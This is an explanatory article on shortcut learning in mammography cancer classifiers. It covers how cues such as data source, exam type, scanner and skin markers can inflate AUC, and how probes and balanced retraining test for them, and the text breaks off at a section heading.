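# Shortcut learning in mammography classifiers and how feature analysis can expose it

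## Mammograms, cancer classifiers and what a shortcut is

A mammography classifier is a computer model, usually a neural network, that takes X-ray images of the breasts and returns a score meant to rise with the chance of cancer. Developers propose using these models as second readers, for triage, and to set aside exams that no radiologist needs to read. A good test result doesn't show what the score is based on. The cancer exams in a collection may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with tumours. For example, they may come from a different hospital or scanner, or from a clinic for women who have already found a lump. A network trained to separate the two groups can use any of these differences as a cue, which researchers call a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut can fail at another hospital, where the cue may not be linked to cancer.

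### The exam and what radiologists look for

A technologist presses each breast between two plates, which spreads out overlapping tissue and reduces the radiation needed. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)*, routine screening in the United States takes two views of each breast: the craniocaudal (CC) view, from the top down, and the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view, at a slant from the side. A standard exam therefore has four images. The second view matters because a mammogram is a flat image of a solid organ, so overlapping normal structures can hide a cancer or imitate one.

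Screening exams are for women without symptoms. Diagnostic exams follow a symptom or an abnormal screen and take images from more angles (National Cancer Institute, *Mammograms*). Cancer is much more common in diagnostic exams. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) used exams from Washington University in St. Louis, where 0.9% of screening exams and 10.2% of diagnostic exams had cancer. So any visible sign that an exam is diagnostic predicts cancer, even without information from the tissue.

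Radiologists describe mammograms using a shared vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) of the American College of Radiology (ACR). ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the current definitions. A mass occupies space in three dimensions and bulges outward along at least part of its edge. A spiculated margin, with lines radiating from the mass, is the classic worrying sign. Calcifications are deposits of calcium, and their shape and arrangement matter more than their presence. Parallel tracks along a blood vessel are typically benign, while fine branching lines are suspicious. Architectural distortion is distorted tissue with no definite mass visible. An asymmetry is a patch of glandular tissue in one breast that does not meet the definition of a mass.

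Breast density is a property of the whole breast. It runs from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense), and at D the tissue itself makes mammography less sensitive. Finally the radiologist assigns the exam a category:

| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Incomplete: more images or earlier mammograms needed | not applicable |
| 1 | Negative | essentially 0% |
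| 2 | Benign finding | essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious (4A, 4B and 4C in rising order) | 2% to 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | not applicable |

### From four images to one score

The model that Tsue and colleagues trained is a typical design. It starts from EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, and takes one mammogram at a time, resized to 1,664 by 1,280 pixels. Layer after layer of learned filters turns the pixels into more abstract patterns, and a pooling step condenses these into a list of 1,280 numbers, the feature vector *h*. The last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

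*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Anything that influences the score must pass through *h*, which is why much of the research on shortcuts examines that vector.

The scores of an exam's four views must be combined into one. Tsue and colleagues averaged the scores of the views of each breast and used the higher average as the exam score, since cancer usually occurs in only one breast. If the left breast's views score 0.10 and 0.20 and the right breast's score 0.70 and 0.50, the averages are 0.15 and 0.60, and the exam score is 0.60. The effect of an irrelevant cue therefore depends on which breast it appears in. In this example, a cue that adds 0.2 to one view of the right breast raises the exam score by 0.1, while the same cue in one view of the left breast doesn't change it.

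### Where the labels come from

To train and test the network, Tsue and colleagues labelled an exam as cancer if a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines) found malignancy within the following 12 months, or if the exam was already in category 6. They labelled an exam as non-cancer if two years of follow-up showed no cancer and no later biopsy found malignancy. They left out exams that fitted neither rule. The 12-month window includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one, so some images are labelled "cancer" although the radiologist who read them found nothing to act on.

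Other collections use weaker labels. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) examined six public mammography datasets in *Label leakage through file headers*. The Chinese collection CMMD has biopsy results, but INbreast, VinDr-Mammo and the Saudi collection KAU-BCMD supply BI-RADS categories, and a model trained on those learns to predict a radiologist's opinion. Biopsy diagnoses can also be wrong. The National Cancer Institute cites an estimate that an expert panel would confirm 92.3% of US breast biopsy diagnoses, with most of the disagreement over atypia (abnormal cells short of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (a non-invasive growth in the milk ducts).

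For shortcuts, though, the label's accuracy matters less than how little information it contains. It is one bit, *y* = 1 or *y* = 0, for a whole image. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, commonly the cross-entropy −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)], which does not include the tumour's position. Two networks that give identical scores incur identical penalties, even if one responds to a spiculated mass and the other to a tag the hospital prints in the corner. Tsue and colleagues gave their network some help with location by first training it on small patches, which for cancers they centred on the radiologist's outline. But the second stage used whole images, and nothing in that stage tied the score to the outlined region.

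### Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and AUC

For every 1,000 women screened in the United States, clinics recall about 100 for further tests, and 5 have cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's round figures. This example assumes that 4 of those 5 are among the 100 recalled.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the test does not flag, here 899 out of 995, or about 90%. (*The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 96% for digital mammography in practice.) Prevalence is the share of the group that has cancer, here 0.5%. Because it is so low, only 4 of the 100 recalled women have cancer.

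Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold for recall, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-cancer, so a score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.50. In the example there are 5 × 995 = 4,975 pairs of one cancer and one non-cancer. If the cancer has the higher score in 4,478 of them, the AUC is 0.90.

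Research collections seldom have the same mix of exams as a screening clinic. Many are enriched datasets, with a far higher share of cancers, because a representative sample contains so few. In the screening test set that Tsue and colleagues drew from OPTIMAM, a British research database, the prevalence was 31.4%. Per 1,000 exams in that set, a reader with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 251 of 314 cancers and 69 of 686 other exams. Nearly four in five flagged exams would be cancers, even though the reader is no more accurate than before.

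None of these measures reflects why a cancer exam got the higher score. A correctly ranked pair adds the same amount to the AUC whether the model ranked it correctly because of the hospital's printed label or because of the tumour.

### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere. A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the cancer label. If a hospital sends women with lumps to its newer scanner, the choice of scanner is a confounder because it is associated with cancer and changes how the image looks. The shortcut is the contrast and sharpness that the newer scanner gives the image. Confounders also make groups harder to compare. If a model does worse at a second hospital, the cause may be the scanner, a younger population or smaller tumours.

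Toufah and colleagues describe work on hip fractures that shows how completely a classifier can depend on shortcuts. A network could identify the scanner model from a pelvic X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and a fracture classifier's performance fell to chance on a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient and hospital variables.

Radiologists' concern about shortcuts comes largely from chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had an AUC of 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The drain is the treatment, so the network did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, with an AUC of 0.85 with a drain and 0.77 without. In *Look What the Probes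 Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues still saw signs of it in a newer model that learns from images and reports together, though the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812) and the drain labels proved unreliable.

Not every non-causal correlation is a defect. Toufah and colleagues report how well a patient's age predicts the label but never reject a dataset over it, because the link may reflect who actually gets cancer. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that people also use context, and that relying on it becomes harmful when the context alone is enough to trigger the prediction.

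### Present, encoded, used

Papers on shortcuts often conflate three claims that need separate tests: that a cue is present in the image, that the model's features encode it, and that the model's score depends on it.

One can test for a cue by training a new model to predict the label from that cue alone. In one copy of KAU-BCMD, Toufah and colleagues separated suspicious from negative exams with an AUC of 1.0000 using only the dimensions of the image file. Resizing all images to a common format removes that cue, but in a public copy of the same dataset, simple statistics of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847 after resizing. A cue can also predict the label without appearing in the image. In one part of CMMD, the serial number in the patient identifier predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.9926. A network given only pixels cannot use the serial number directly, but it might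 detect some change in the images that correlates with it.

The usual way to test whether the features encode the cue is with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the feature vector *h* of the finished cancer model as its input. Tsue and colleagues used one to distinguish two Hologic scanner models. A network they trained on the images distinguished the scanners with an AUC of 0.978, while a probe on the features of their final cancer model reached 0.680. The model's 1,280 features still contained some scanner information, but much of it was harder to extract than from the images.

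Dependence is a stronger claim than either. The score depends on a cue, or uses it, if changing the cue while holding everything else fixed changes the score. If a change of scanner shifts the feature vector by an amount *d*, the sum that determines the score shifts by *w* · *d*. A probe has different weights, *v*, which are trained to make *v* · *d* large, and *w* need not point the same way. In a toy model with two features, where the first tracks the tumour, the second tracks the scanner and *w* = (1, 0), a probe can identify the scanner perfectly even though the scanner has no effect on the score. So when Tsue and colleagues take their scanner figures as "implying the use of scanner model features in malignancy prediction", they claim more than a probe can show. Only the reverse inference is valid. If a model uses a cue, its features must encode that cue and its input must contain it.

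*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) measures how much a model depends on a cue by adding the cue to an image and recording the probability the model then gives to the class associated with it. The original image must lack the cue, and the model must not already assign the image to that class. This is easy to do with a printed label, which can be pasted in or painted out. It is harder with a scanner's signature, which affects every pixel, so an edit that changes it may also alter how the tumour looks.

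### Evidence outside the lesion

Mammograms contain different kinds of features that predict cancer without being the cancer itself, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as errors.

Some shortcuts are plainly artefacts, such as view markers (the markings outside the breast that give the side and the view), the contrast and brightness typical of a scanner, and traces of how someone exported the file. These contain no biology but can still predict the label. Tsue and colleagues got better-than-chance results on the St. Louis data from a model that was given the view markers but not the breast.

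Others are traces of earlier care, like the chest drain. After a biopsy the doctor may leave a small metal clip at the site, so a clip is a sign of past suspicion. Surgery leaves scars and sometimes calcified sutures. ACR's lexicon has an entry for these sutures and lists implants and mastectomy as special cases. Where a dataset counts category 6 exams as cancer, some of its positive images come from women who have already had the biopsy, and a model could score well on them by finding the clip. According to the National Cancer Institute, 4% to 10% of breast biopsies find atypia, which is a risk factor, so a past biopsy can be informative about a woman's future risk, but it does not show that she has a tumour today.

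Shortcuts are hardest to tell from valid signals when the feature is in the breast tissue itself. Dense breasts have a higher cancer risk than fatty ones, and Tsue and colleagues accept that a model that learns this correlation may have learned a valid signal. Tissue texture and differences between the two breasts raise the same question. Asymmetry is also hard to class as either lesion or background, because radiologists following the ACR form should treat a new or more conspicuous focal asymmetry as suspicious.

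Whether density is the right evidence depends on what the model is meant to do. If a woman has extremely dense breasts and no lesion, a model that predicts her risk over the coming years may be correct to score her above a woman with fatty breasts. But if a model meant to detect cancer flags her for recall because of density alone, the radiologist has nothing to biopsy. A detector that outputs a probability could reasonably start from the woman's prior risk, as a doctor would, and density would then have a legitimate place in the score. However, the score would no longer measure only visible evidence of a lesion.

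With a 12-month labelling window, an exam can count as cancer even if the tumour was too small to see or had not yet formed. A model can legitimately give such an exam a high score only by estimating risk from the background tissue. A developer who trains on these labels is therefore training for both detection and risk prediction, even if the product is marketed as a detector. Until the developer says which task the score is for, evidence that the model relies on density does not establish a fault.

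## Experiments that isolate view markers, data source, exam type and scanner

Tsue and colleagues examined four possible shortcuts separately: view markers, source dataset, exam type and scanner model. For each one, they looked for signs that a cancer classifier relied on the cue. For the first three, they also tried to remove the cue by editing the images or changing the mix of training exams. Whiterabbit AI, a vendor of mammography software, funded the work.

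### Two datasets and three models

The US exams come from Washington University in St. Louis (2008 to 2017) and the UK exams from OPTIMAM (2011 to 2015). The training data held 120,112 US exams with 3,467 cancers and 16,693 UK exams with 5,655 cancers, so the UK supplied 12% of the exams but 62% of the cancers. Tsue and colleagues divided each dataset by patient, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Most of their results concern the screening exams in the two test sets:

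| Screening test set | Exams with cancer | Exams without cancer | Prevalence | Mean age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 102 | 11,491 | 0.9% | 57.1 |
| UK | 590 | 1,290 | 31.4% | 63.3 |

The US set has the cancer prevalence of an ordinary screening clinic, while the UK set is enriched with cancers. Women in the UK set are also older, and Black women account for 29% of the US training exams but only 3% of the UK ones. "Data source" therefore combines several cues, which are the scanner settings, the population and anything else that differs between one St. Louis hospital and the British collection.

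All three cancer models use the EfficientNet-B0 design and the same training settings, and each successive model adds one remedy. For the original model, Tsue and colleagues erased every marking outside the breast. For the dataset-balanced model, they also sampled cancers equally from the two countries during training, and did the same for non-cancers. For the screening-only model, they kept both changes and excluded diagnostic exams.

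### Four checks

Tsue and colleagues distinguish dataset bias from model bias. Dataset bias means that cancer is more common in exams with some values of an attribute, such as those from the UK, than in other exams. Model bias means that the model gives higher scores to exams with those values. Dataset bias makes the attribute useful for predicting cancer, and model bias is a sign that the model learned to use it.

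They began by comparing prevalence across the values of each attribute, which reveals dataset bias.

Then they compared the distributions of UK and US scores, separately for cancers and non-cancers. Otherwise, UK scores would be higher simply because more of the UK women in the set have cancer. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. If 80% of US non-cancers score below 0.3 but only 50% of UK non-cancers do, the KS statistic is at least 0.30.

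They also built two deliberately unbalanced test sets. The bias-aligned subset pairs UK cancers with US non-cancers, so a model that scores UK exams higher ranks more pairs correctly. The bias-conflicting subset pairs US cancers with UK non-cancers, where the same tendency causes errors. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposed the same construction for text classifiers, with an identity group in place of the UK exams.

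Finally, they tried to predict the attribute itself, separately with a new network trained on the images and with a logistic regression probe on the cancer model's 1,280 features. They fitted the probe on the validation exams and scored it on the test exams.

The score distributions and the two subsets come closest to testing whether a model uses a cue, because both depend on the model's output. But neither controls for differences between patients. If UK cancers were larger on average, or UK non-cancers included more benign lumps, UK exams could score higher without any shortcut. If retraining the model on changed data shrinks the gap on the same test exams, differences between the test patients can't explain the part that disappeared.

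### View markers

View markers contain no information about tissue, so Tsue and colleagues could test them alone by erasing the breast from every image and training a network on what remained. The network's AUC was 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) on the US data and 0.542 (0.514 to 0.572) on the UK data.

They attribute the US result to missing markers. In the US training images, cancer was about twice as common where there was no marker (2.6% against 1.2%), so a missing marker was itself a cue. Other cues, such as the marker's brightness or position, may also have contributed. In the US test images, 43% of cancer images and 24% of the others had no marker, so a score based only on whether a marker was present would have an AUC of about 0.59. The comparison with the US result is rough, because those counts cover single images from screening and diagnostic exams together.

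In the UK data, only about 3% of images had a marker, and the association between markers and cancer was unstable. Cancer was more common in images with markers than in those without in the training data (20.4% against 17.7%), but slightly less common in the test data (18.3% against 19.2%).

The experiment shows that the cue is present and that a network can learn it, but not that a network would still use the marker when the image also shows the breast, which predicts cancer far better. Testing that would require two classifiers that differ only in whether their training images include the markers. Tsue and colleagues report no such comparison, because they removed the markers even from the images used for their original model. Their evidence therefore does not support listing view markers among the shortcuts that their models "exploited during training".

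Erasing the markers is still sensible, because it removes no breast tissue. Some dataset curators do something similar before release. *CSAW-M* (2021), a mammography dataset, describes a procedure that finds the outlines of bright regions, sets aside the largest (the breast) and anything below it, and paints over the region nearest the top right corner, where the text almost always is. This removes the printed label but leaves differences in contrast, brightness and other features inside the breast.

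### Data source and the AUC paradox

The original model had an AUC of 0.838 on US screening exams and 0.892 on UK ones. On the two sets combined, its AUC was 0.945, higher than on either alone. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox and treat it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data differs from the pattern in every group.

The explanation is in the cancer/non-cancer pairs that the AUC counts. Pooling creates pairs that did not exist before, with the cancer from one country and the non-cancer from the other. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general rule:

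AUC(pooled) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *pᵢ* *qⱼ* *Aᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of cancers that come from site *i*, *qⱼ* is the share of non-cancers from site *j*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is the probability that a cancer from site *i* outscores a non-cancer from site *j*. The pooled AUC is therefore an average of four AUCs, weighted by how many pairs each contributes. (*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) states the same rule with counts of pairs in place of shares.)

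The two test sets together have 692 cancers and 12,781 non-cancers, which form 8,844,452 cancer/non-cancer pairs. Because 85% of the cancers are from the UK and 90% of the non-cancers are from the US, about 77% of the pairs match a UK cancer with a US non-cancer. These are exactly the pairs that a preference for UK exams ranks correctly.

Two of the four AUCs are the published figures for each country. Tsue and colleagues put the gap between the other two, the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting AUCs, at 0.367. If *A* is the bias-aligned AUC, then

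0.945 = 0.133 × 0.838 + 0.086 × 0.892 + 0.767 × *A* + 0.015 × (*A* − 0.367)

which gives *A* ≈ 0.98 and a bias-conflicting AUC of about 0.61. The same calculation works for the dataset-balanced model, with its gap of 0.092. In the table, "arithmetic" marks the values that come from this calculation on rounded figures.

| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Share of pairs | AUC, original model | AUC, dataset-balanced model |
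| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | US | 76.7% | 0.98 (arithmetic) | 0.93 (arithmetic) |
| US | US | 13.3% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 8.6% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 1.5% | 0.61 (arithmetic) | 0.84 (arithmetic) |

The original model thus ranked US cancers above healthy UK exams only slightly more often than chance. This hardly affects the pooled AUC, because such pairs are only 1.5% of the total.

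This mixture can greatly inflate AUC. A classifier that recognised only the country would have an AUC of 0.50 within each country but 0.88 on the pooled set. It would rank every UK cancer above every US non-cancer, rank every US cancer below every UK non-cancer, and tie on the remaining pairs. Its pooled AUC would be higher than the original model's AUC on US exams.

Tsue and colleagues also worked out how large the inflation should be under a simple assumption about the scores. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, that cancers score *a* higher than non-cancers on average, and that every exam from one site gets an extra *m*. Both sites then have the same AUC, Φ(*a*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but the pooled AUC differs from it by

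[Φ((*a* + *m*)/√2) − Φ(*a*/√2)] (1 − *p*₀) *p*₁ + [Φ((*a* − *m*)/√2) − Φ(*a*/√2)] *p*₀ (1 − *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of cancers and of non-cancers that come from the favoured site. The first half of the formula is the gain from bias-aligned pairs and the second half is the loss from bias-conflicting ones. With no extra score (*m* = 0) both vanish. In one simulation, two sets with an AUC of 0.70 each, prevalences of 20% and 80% and a very large *m* gave a pooled AUC of 0.85. If the favoured site has the lower prevalence, pooling lowers the AUC instead.

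This bell-curve model can be used to estimate *m* from the four AUCs in the table if *a* is allowed to differ between the two countries. The estimate is about 1.0 for the original model, which means that a UK exam scored about one standard deviation higher than a US exam with the same diagnosis. For the dataset-balanced model it is about 0.13. Both estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption, which Tsue and colleagues list among their limitations.

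A shift of this size matters in practice even though it doesn't change the AUC within either country. Suppose a developer sets the recall threshold so that 90% of US women without cancer fall below it. Only about 61% of UK women without cancer would fall below it with *m* = 1.0, compared with about 87% with *m* = 0.13. Developers should report AUCs for separate groups, but these can miss a shortcut too. Kallus and Zhou found the same problem in a score trained on data about reoffending. Its AUCs were similar, at 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But it rated a white defendant who reoffended as riskier than a Black defendant who did not in only 60% of pairs, against 81% with the races reversed.

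### What balancing fixed and what it left

In the original training data, 62% of cancers but only 9% of non-cancers came from the UK, so the network could easily reduce its training penalty by recognising UK images. With equal sampling, half the cancers and half the non-cancers come from each country, so the country no longer helps predict the label, although the network can still distinguish the two sources.

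The remedy worked well by most of Tsue and colleagues' measures. The gap between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets fell from 0.367 to 0.092, the KS statistic fell, and the AUC rose within both countries, to 0.861 in the US and 0.918 in the UK. This is the study's best evidence that a mammography model used a shortcut. Both models had the same test exams, architecture and training settings, so differences between US and UK patients cannot explain the reduction in the gap, though they might explain some of the remaining 0.092.

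The pooled AUC, however, fell from 0.945 to 0.920. After Tsue and colleagues removed diagnostic exams from training, the pooled AUC fell again, to 0.905, while the US AUC rose again, to 0.882. A developer who chose among the three models by pooled AUC would have picked the one that does worst in each country. Tsue and colleagues avoided a similar mistake during training by keeping the epoch with the highest average of the two countries' validation AUCs instead of the one with the highest pooled AUC.

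They suggest avoiding the inflation at test time by either reporting each group separately or giving the groups the same prevalence. Equal prevalence doesn't recover the within-site AUC when the shift is large, because AUC then falls more on bias-conflicting pairs than it rises on bias-aligned pairs. If all four pairings in the table had equal weight, the original model's pooled AUC would be about 0.83, slightly below its AUC in either country, and the dataset-balanced model's would be about 0.89. The pooled AUC would then understate performance rather than inflate it, and the better model would rank first.

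Tsue and colleagues varied the UK share of a fixed-size test set while keeping each country's prevalence constant. The original model's AUC rose sharply once any UK exams were included, kept rising until they made up about 30% of the set, and then fell. The dataset-balanced model's AUC varied much less, but it was still higher on mixed sets than on either country alone.

### Exam type

Exam type was another possible shortcut, because 10.2% of diagnostic exams in the US test data had cancer, against 0.9% of screening exams. The AUC was again higher for the pooled exams than for either type alone. The dataset-balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on US screening exams, 0.862 on diagnostic exams and 0.903 on both together. In the pooled data, about 61% of the pairs of one cancer and one non-cancer exam combined a diagnostic cancer with a screening non-cancer. The pooled AUC therefore implies an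 average AUC of about 0.92 for pairs that cross exam types.

Tsue and colleagues saw no paradox in the UK data, where the pooled AUC of 0.915 fell between the AUCs for diagnostic exams (0.764) and screening exams (0.918). They attributed this to the small number of diagnostic exams (243).

Exam type is a less clear-cut shortcut than data source, because cancer really is more common in diagnostic exams than in screening exams. A model that scores diagnostic exams higher may estimate their risk about correctly, but exam type is no help in a screening clinic, where every exam is the same type.

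The remedy was to train on screening exams alone, and the table shows its effect along with that of the earlier one.

| Test exams | Original | Dataset-balanced | Screening-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and UK screening, pooled | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| US screening | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| UK screening | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| US diagnostic | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| UK diagnostic | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
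| US screening and diagnostic, pooled | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.862 |
| US screening, older scanner | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.925 |
| US screening, newer scanner | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| UK screening, older scanner | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.919 |
| UK screening, newer scanner | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.882 |

This change removed 2,617 of the 3,467 US training cancers. The US screening AUC still rose from 0.861 (confidence interval 0.818 to 0.898) to 0.882 (0.844 to 0.912), though the intervals overlap widely. The paradox disappeared in the US data, and the gap between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets narrowed in both countries. AUC on diagnostic exams fell, so the change suits a product meant only for screening.

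The screening AUC may be higher because the model lost a shortcut or because it was trained on the same kind of exam it was tested on, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. The narrower gap between subsets is better evidence of a lost shortcut than the AUC is. All the intervals come from resampling the test exams 10,000 times, so they don't reflect how much the result might change after retraining the model.

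### Scanner model

The two scanners were the Hologic Selenia and its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. In both test sets, cancer was more common among exams from the newer machine (1.2% versus 0.3% in the US and 64.4% versus 29.8% in the UK). The screening-only model generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer machine. The bias-aligned subset combined cancers from the newer machine with non-cancers from the older one, and the gap was 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK.

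No paradox appeared. The US AUC was 0.925 on the older machine, 0.860 on the newer one and 0.882 overall. The pair counts help explain why. In the US, only 30% of pairs combined a cancer from the newer machine with a non-cancer from the older one, and 56% came entirely from the newer machine. In the UK, 88% of pairs came entirely from the older machine, so the overall AUC could hardly differ from that machine's AUC, and both were 0.919. A model can therefore favour one scanner without this showing in the pooled AUC.

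The evidence that the model used the scanner as a shortcut is much weaker than the evidence that it used the data source. The bias-conflicting subset contains only 14 cancers in the US and 31 non-cancers in the UK, so a few unusual exams could produce gaps of this size. Tsue and colleagues also had too few US exams from the older machine to retrain the model on data balanced by scanner, and without that test they could not separate the scanner's effect from differences between patients. The newer machine might have served women with more suspicious findings, for example, or it might show real abnormalities more clearly.

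### What the probes add

Tsue and colleagues tried to predict all three attributes from single images and from the features of each cancer model. These are the AUCs:

| Attribute predicted from | Data source | Exam type | Scanner model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, with a new network | 0.954 | 0.798 | 0.978 |
| Features of the original model | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.669 |
| Features of the dataset-balanced model | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
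| Features of the screening-only model | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

Each remedy reduced the information about its target but made another attribute easier to predict. Balancing the datasets lowered the figure for data source from 0.872 to 0.692 but raised the figure for scanner from 0.669 to 0.723. Dropping diagnostic exams lowered the figure for exam type from 0.727 to 0.642 but brought the figure for data source back up to 0.726. The features of all three models contained information about every one of these attributes.

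These figures don't measure how much a model used a cue, because a probe learns its own weights. Glocker, Jones and colleagues make the same point about chest X-ray models in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023).

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed that models can encode an attribute equally well but differ greatly in how much they use it. They trained models to find fluid around the lungs and added a second output for age to vary how much information the features held about the patient's age. They did this with the original data, with biased data in which age and disease had an artificially strong link, and with balanced data in which they had removed the link. Then they compared models trained on the biased and balanced data whose features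 predicted age equally well, with an average error of about nine years, so a probe for age would have given the same result for both groups. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much disease classifiers depend on patient attributes by deleting information about them. The study took features from six general-purpose image models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, and retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict (AUC 0.942), but removing it lowered disease AUCs by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to predict (AUC 0.774), but removing it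 lowered them by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The strength of the association between attribute and disease in the data by itself explained about half of the variation in dependence. That finding supports starting an audit with prevalence, as Tsue and colleagues did.

A low probe result doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. After Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear trace of sex, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97. Tsue and colleagues used only logistic regression, so their 0.692 for data source means that the information became harder to recover with a linear model, and more of it may remain in another form.

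Other automated detectors also need to be used with care. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 13 methods that look for shortcuts in a model's features, and three of them reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none.

For the mammography models, the probes mostly support what the scores already showed. For data source, the probe result fell along with the gap between subsets, and the gap is the evidence that the model used data source. For the scanner, an AUC of 0.680 from the features adds little to evidence based on 14 cancers. A more direct test, following Kim and colleagues, would be to subtract the scanner's trace from the features and see whether the cancer scores change.

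### Printed text and skin markers in other studies

In the workshop abstract *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues report that a breast cancer classifier's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.682 when they removed mammograms containing text from the test set. The drop is consistent with a text shortcut, but removing images also changes which cancers and non-cancers remain, and those with text may have been easier to classify. Painting over the text and scoring the same images again would have avoided this problem. The abstract does not name the dataset or give the number of images.

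Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, studied objects that appear bright on the X-ray, including the small markers that staff stick to the skin. A circle marks a mole and a triangle marks a lump that someone can feel. The researchers hand-labelled 22,012 images from EMBED, a large US dataset, trained a detector on them and used it to find such objects in all 398,458 images. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish normal mammograms from the rest. Its positive label was any BI-RADS category above 1 or a proven cancer, so it covers many benign findings as well as cancers. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

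| Object in the image | Share of images with a positive label | Classifier's AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 0.86 |
| Circular skin marker | 18% | 0.86 |
| Triangular skin marker | 66% | 0.79 |
| Breast implant | 19% | 0.72 |
| Support device, such as a pacemaker | 29% | 0.83 |

Circles and triangles are both small bright shapes on the skin, but only triangles are associated with a positive label, and the classifier did worse only on images with triangles. At a single threshold for the whole test set, it called nearly all of these images positive, including the normal ones. This is what one would expect if the classifier had learned to treat triangles as evidence for a positive label. The result is not conclusive, because women with a lump may also have tissue that looks more suspicious, and Schueppert and colleagues did not erase the triangles to see whether the scores fell.

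Poor results in a subgroup are not enough to identify a shortcut. The AUC was lowest for images with implants, but these images had a positive label no more often than images with no object, so implants were of little use as a cue. The AUC was perhaps low because implants hide tissue and few training images had them.

More recent studies address the question less directly. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows models giving weight to regions outside the breast, such as chest fat, but only in individual images from the VinDr-Mammo dataset, and it does not test markers. In *SpurBreast*, a study of breast MRI, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) searched more than 100 attributes of patients, devices and protocols for misleading correlations. The strongest involved the magnet's field strength and image orientation. They released datasets with and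 without these correlations so that others can run controlled tests.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the four checks on other mammograms. The pair-counting rule behind the AUC paradox doesn't need replication, since it is a mathematical identity that applies to any pooled test set. But the size of the shortcuts depends on the two datasets and how their curators assembled them. All the test exams came from the same two sources as the training exams, so it remains unknown whether the balanced models would do better than the original at a third hospital. The four checks work only for recorded attributes that fall into clear groups. Tsue and colleagues note that a model could also rely on a continuous attribute or one that nobody has thought to label.

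## Tests across datasets, scanners and acquisition settings

Tsue and colleagues tested their models on exams from the same two collections that supplied the training data. Other researchers have tested models on exams from a different hospital, manufacturer or scanner, and performance often falls. A shortcut can cause this fall, but so can domain shift, even in a model that never learned a misleading cue. A network's filters suit the images it trained on, and a new scanner may show the same tumour with a contrast or grain that those filters handle badly.

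### Telling domain shift from a shortcut

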